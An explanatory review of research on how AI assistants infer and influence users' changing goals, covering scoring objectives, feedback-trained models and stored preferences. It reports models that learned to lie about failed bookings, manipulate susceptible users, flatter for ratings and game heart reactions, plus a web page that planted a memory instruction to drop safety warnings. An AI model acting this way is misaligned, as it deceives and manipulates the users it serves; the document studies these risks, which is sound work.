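In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) studied 53,600 edits that 1,141 developers made after accepting code suggestions. Developers abandoned 31 percent of the suggestions within 15 minutes, so an assistant has little time to learn from the first correction. Of the edits, 56 percent changed what the code did, while others renamed things, fixed errors or removed the suggestion.

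The researchers then gave models the suggestion and the developer's first edit and asked for the final code. The strongest models often changed too much and undid the developer's edit, restoring a version the developer had just rejected. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, predictions averaged 0.27 for edits that changed the code's function and 0.35 for small adjustments such as renaming. Edits that change function are also the most likely to follow from a new goal. But the original suggestion may have been wrong for the developer's existing goal, and the edit looks the same in both cases.

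Chat messages have a similar ambiguity. *Programming by Chat* (2026), which analyses 11,579 coding sessions, has a category for messages that redirect the assistant when its code runs but doesn't do what the user intended. A user whose intention has just changed might send the same message. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) uses typing, pauses, corrections and navigation to predict whether a developer will welcome a suggestion. An assistant could use such predictions to decide when to ask about a suspected change.

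Other systems watch the whole screen. The one in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) turns screenshots and other activity into statements about the user, each with a confidence level. For example, it can infer from a message thread with a friend that the user is getting ready for a wedding. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) uses what users do to infer what they may think or feel, which the screen doesn't show. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) connects single operations to activities and then to long-term strivings. Most earlier systems covered only one task or session, or asked users to state their goals.

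What counts as a goal change depends on how broadly the assistant describes goals. An assistant that tracks only tasks would report a change every few minutes, while one that tracks only life goals would not notice when the user gives up on a spreadsheet and no longer wants help with it.

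## When the assistant influences the goals it infers

An assistant could detect every goal change correctly and still serve people badly if it had caused some of those changes itself. Suppose a cook wants a parfait, and the robot is clumsy at layering fruit but very good with a blender. Helping with the parfait is worth 6 to the cook. The robot could instead put the blender on the counter and talk about smoothies until the cook wants one. The result is then worth 10 by the cook's new goal but only 2 by the old one. (These numbers are invented.)

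If the designers score the robot by the goal the cook had at the start, leaving the cook alone scores 6 and the nudge scores 2. If they score it by the cook's current goal, the nudge scores 10 and leaving the cook alone still scores 6. The robot doesn't need to intend to manipulate the cook, because training reinforces whatever scores well. More accurate goal inference doesn't prevent this, since the cook does want a smoothie by then.

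Some influence is useful, as when a robot fetches oats so that the cook's next move shows which dish they are making. The hard part is writing a scoring rule that allows helpful influence without also rewarding unhelpful influence.

### Rewards that actions can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

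- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible reward parameters, θ, which describe how the person evaluates what happens
- the assistant's possible actions, a
- a transition function, P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)
- a reward function R_θ for each value of θ

In the standard assistance game, θ is hidden from the assistant but never changes. In this setting, an action can change θ as well as the world. θ is the cook's goal in the kitchen example, but Carroll and colleagues define it more broadly to include beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects a person's evaluations.

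They count an assistant as influencing the person if it changes the probabilities of the ways θ could develop, compared with doing nothing. Without the nudge, the cook would have kept wanting a parfait, so the nudge counts as influence.

The model doesn't specify which θ should be used to score policies. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer, but once he believed them he would always want to see them. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

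Most people would side with the original Bob, but the scores of 6, 10 and 2 would also fit influence that seems welcome, such as a robot introducing the cook to a new dish that they come to love. A designer therefore can't tell good influence from bad by the scores alone.

### Eight ways to score the assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. To apply them all to the kitchen example, suppose that the cook would make a parfait alone if the robot did nothing. This outcome is worth 4 under the parfait goal and 1 under the smoothie goal. If the robot helps with the parfait, the outcome is worth 6 under the parfait goal and still 1 under the smoothie goal. The nudge itself yields no reward until the smoothie is ready.

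| Objective | What does the scoring | Robot's choice | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's goal at each moment | Nudge | Rewards moving people to goals that are easier to serve |
| Final reward | The goal at the end | Nudge | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The goal at the start | Parfait | Resists genuine changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The goals the person would have had without the assistant | Parfait | Gives no credit for better goals that the person reaches only with help |
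| Constrained real-time reward | The goal at each moment, with any influence on goals forbidden | Parfait | Rules out teaching as well as manipulation |
| Myopic reward | The current goal, one step ahead | Parfait | Makes the assistant less capable and still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One goal that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to decide what is right for the person |
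| ParetoUD | Every goal the person could come to have | Parfait | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring an assistant by a person's initial goal can lock the person into that goal. If the cook decides for their own reasons not to make the parfait, a robot scored this way does better by talking them back into it. The objective can also reward changing someone's goals. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant scored by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

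ParetoUD stands for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. A policy passes the first test if

value of the policy under θ ≥ value of inaction under θ, for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that no other passing policy can improve on for one goal without doing worse for another. Helping with the parfait passes because it raises the parfait score from 4 to 6 and leaves the smoothie score at 1. The nudge fails because it lowers the parfait score from 4 to 2. But if helping used up the yogurt and lowered the smoothie score from 1 to 0, it would fail too, and the robot would have to stand still even though the cook wants a parfait and not a smoothie.

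According to Carroll and colleagues, existing training methods roughly match some of these objectives. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles optimising real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles optimising final reward, because annotators judge an answer after it has affected them. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it over long conversations resembles optimising initial reward.

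Changing how far ahead the assistant looks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the nudge annoys the cook enough to reduce reward by 20, but makes every later breakfast worth 10 instead of 6. The total gain exceeds the loss only from the sixth breakfast on, so only an assistant that plans that far ahead has a reason to try the nudge. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a permanent change from one reward function to another leaves the person with a higher average reward, real-time scoring favours influence once the horizon is long enough. A short horizon can also favour influence. Clickbait raises engagement now but erodes trust later, so a short-sighted system chooses it and a longer-sighted one may not.

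All this assumes that the designers already know every reward function and how each action changes it. Even with better inference, they would therefore still have to choose between the eight objectives.

### Influence within limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes the ParetoUD test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. They think influence is unavoidable and often fine, and propose to limit it. Their assistant maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints. One caps the conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how strongly the person would reject the course of events, judging by their final preferences.

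The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward. After a successful nudge, the cook values the smoothie at 10 and sees nothing to regret. A separate limit on manipulation would have to catch this case, using a measure that doesn't rely on the cook's later approval. Kanwal and Tran offer their model as a starting point and haven't tested it on an assistant.

How a goal changed may matter more than who approves of the change afterwards. Keswani and colleagues argue that alignment requires understanding the mechanism behind a change. An assistant can keep a record of its own actions, so it could treat a goal change that closely follows its suggestion as weaker evidence of what the person wants, and check with them before acting on it.

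The company behind an assistant may prefer not to make that distinction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually shifts users towards commercially or politically valuable preferences and then appears to be serving them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, so such a shift would change what they aim for.

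### What models learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can learn this kind of influence. The researchers trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings if they heard about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. With the second tactic, which is another form of the kitchen nudge, the model learned to talk users out of a goal it couldn't serve.

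In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, and only 2 percent of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. It recognised the susceptible users from clues in their background descriptions, such as a mention that they were gullible.

Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 percent of the training set. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task it led the assistant to replace lies with subtler attempts to discourage users. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often did not change.

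The users in these experiments were language models. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. The researchers had given those agents hidden objectives, so the result shows that such influence can work, but not that training on feedback produces it.

In a milder case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI thinks several changes combined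 to cause the problem, so the ratings may explain only part of it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis implies that this change should expose influence whose harms appear later, but could also reward influence that works too slowly for short-term feedback to capture.

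Han, Chen and colleagues deliberately ran a similar experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a model partly to attract heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 percent of messages. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts got 28 percent more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score was 16 percent lower. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, which would give it less information about what users want.

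Williams and colleagues' models had clues about which users were susceptible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied training without such clues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong, using the community's verdict as the correct answer.

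Before training, the model cleared 34 percent of the posters who were at fault. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users. The rise was only slightly smaller for at-fault posters who asked the model to say if they were wrong (11 points) than for those who made no request (13 points).

When the model could read each user's goal during training, it learned to tell validation-seekers they were not at fault at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not that was true, and became stricter with other users. Its verdicts did not track fault better than before training in either case. Zhang and colleagues tested mainly one small model with simulated users, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants.

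*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a constraint for such cases: the model must be no more sycophantic than it was before preference training. Among the policies that meet this constraint, developers would choose the one closest to the usual trained policy. Developers already know how to measure sycophancy, but a new form of influence, such as saying goodbye early, would need its own constraint.

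### What people do and what they endorse

People can also approve of help in the moment and reject it later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which a user handed over value judgements or personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

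Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings could also reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. Their data can't show what the same users would have thought of a different answer.

One response is to let what people say they want override what their behaviour suggests. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues for this in news recommendations. For example, someone whose friend may be seriously ill might read about the illness for two weeks, then lose interest when the test results are reassuring, but the feed may keep returning to the subject. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, since someone might watch a video to the end because they enjoyed it, feared it or wanted to check whether it was true.

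Trattner wants an explicit pause to last for its stated period unless the user changes it. Some platforms now accept written requests, but Meta combines them with its existing signals about behaviour, so a user can't tell when those signals will outweigh a request. The same could happen with the kitchen robot. Suppose it treats "no smoothies this month" as evidence that makes a smoothie 1,000 times less likely, while each use of the blender makes one 12 times more likely. Three uses then outweigh the request, because 12 × 12 × 12 is 1,728. Under a rule like Trattner's, the robot could still help with a smoothie the cook had started, but it wouldn't suggest one.

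People can't always say what they want, and asking them can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read about its survival rate but not when they read about the equivalent death rate. Preferences also shift depending on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A robot that asks "Would you like something quick?" may make the person want something quick.

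Stated wishes can conflict too. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that request and order fast food. Doing what she says doesn't settle which request counts. A stated wish is probably most useful as a limit on what the assistant does unprompted. If someone's behaviour keeps contradicting their stated wish, the assistant can ask whether they still hold it. Trattner accepts that people who never state a preference or open the settings still need safe defaults.

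### When a stored preference removes a warning

Even a preference the user has stated can cause harm if the assistant applies it too widely. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday questions, each with two or three critical points a good answer should include. In one question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. The answer should warn about carbon monoxide. With a stored preference for very short answers and no warnings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replied only "Under an eave or awning."

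The preference reached the assistant's memory in different ways. In one condition, the memory recorded that the user preferred short, simple answers. In another, the model wrote its own notes after a chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms. In a third, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a visible line telling AI assistants to remember that the user wanted short answers without warnings. The table shows how often answers missed at least one critical point.

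| Model | No preference stored | Stated by the user | Inferred from a remark | Planted by a web page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 29% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 14% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 16% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 9% | 3% |

Between 78 and 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing after a stated preference, and 75 to 94 percent gave none after an inferred one. The evidence on inferred preferences is weaker, though. When Cahyono compared them with notes from the same chat without the anxious remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase, of 8 points. Part of the effect came from simply having had an earlier chat.

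Stored preferences also led models to make choices for users that depended on the users' values, such as which type of life insurance to buy. Without a stored preference, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3 percent of answers. With a stored preference for short answers, Gemini did so in 38 percent and DeepSeek in 33 percent, even though the preference was only about length.

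When instructed never to leave out important information and to say when they had shortened an answer, the models disclosed most gaps but still left out much of the content. A better fix was to have the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, then write a simple answer that included them. In a test that combined several cues for brevity, DeepSeek missed a critical point in 47 percent of answers with no fix, 31 percent with the instruction and 19 percent with the list.

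Cahyono didn't find that the planted preference led to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20 to 23 percent of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition. But a capable model can fill gaps from its own knowledge, and people may not be able to. Omissions could also make a wrong inference harder to correct. Users who never see a warning have no reason to ask for more detail, and the assistant may take their silence as evidence that they like short answers. Cahyono recommends that assistants record where each stored belief came from and let users see it.

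### Consent to being observed

People can object to an inference only if they know that the assistant is making it. A Meta user who taps a heart to react to a message may not realise that the tap can help train a model. Even people who agree to wear a sensor may not expect everything the system infers from it, as happened with the customer whom Huang and Mutlu's smoothie robot unsettled.

According to Trattner, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Very large platforms and search engines must also offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. This lets people decline personalised recommendations, but it isn't the same as asking their permission before observing them.
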